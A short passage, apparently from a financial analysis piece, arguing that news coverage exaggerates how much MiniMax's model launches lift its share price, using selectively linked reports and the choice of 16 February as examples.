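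News coverage also makes launches seem to lift share prices more than they do. A model release makes a better story when the company's shares jump than when nothing happens. The 每日经济新闻 article on M4 links to four earlier reports about MiniMax's shares, and all four describe gains of 13% or more. Two of those gains came between 9 July and 5 August, a period when the shares fell about 15% overall.

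Choosing 16 February has the same problem, because that day drew attention for its 25% gain. It was the third trading session after M2.5 came out. In the first session, MiniMax's shares rose 14.6%, less than the 17.2% they rose on the first day after M4 came out, when they traded at about a quarter of the price.
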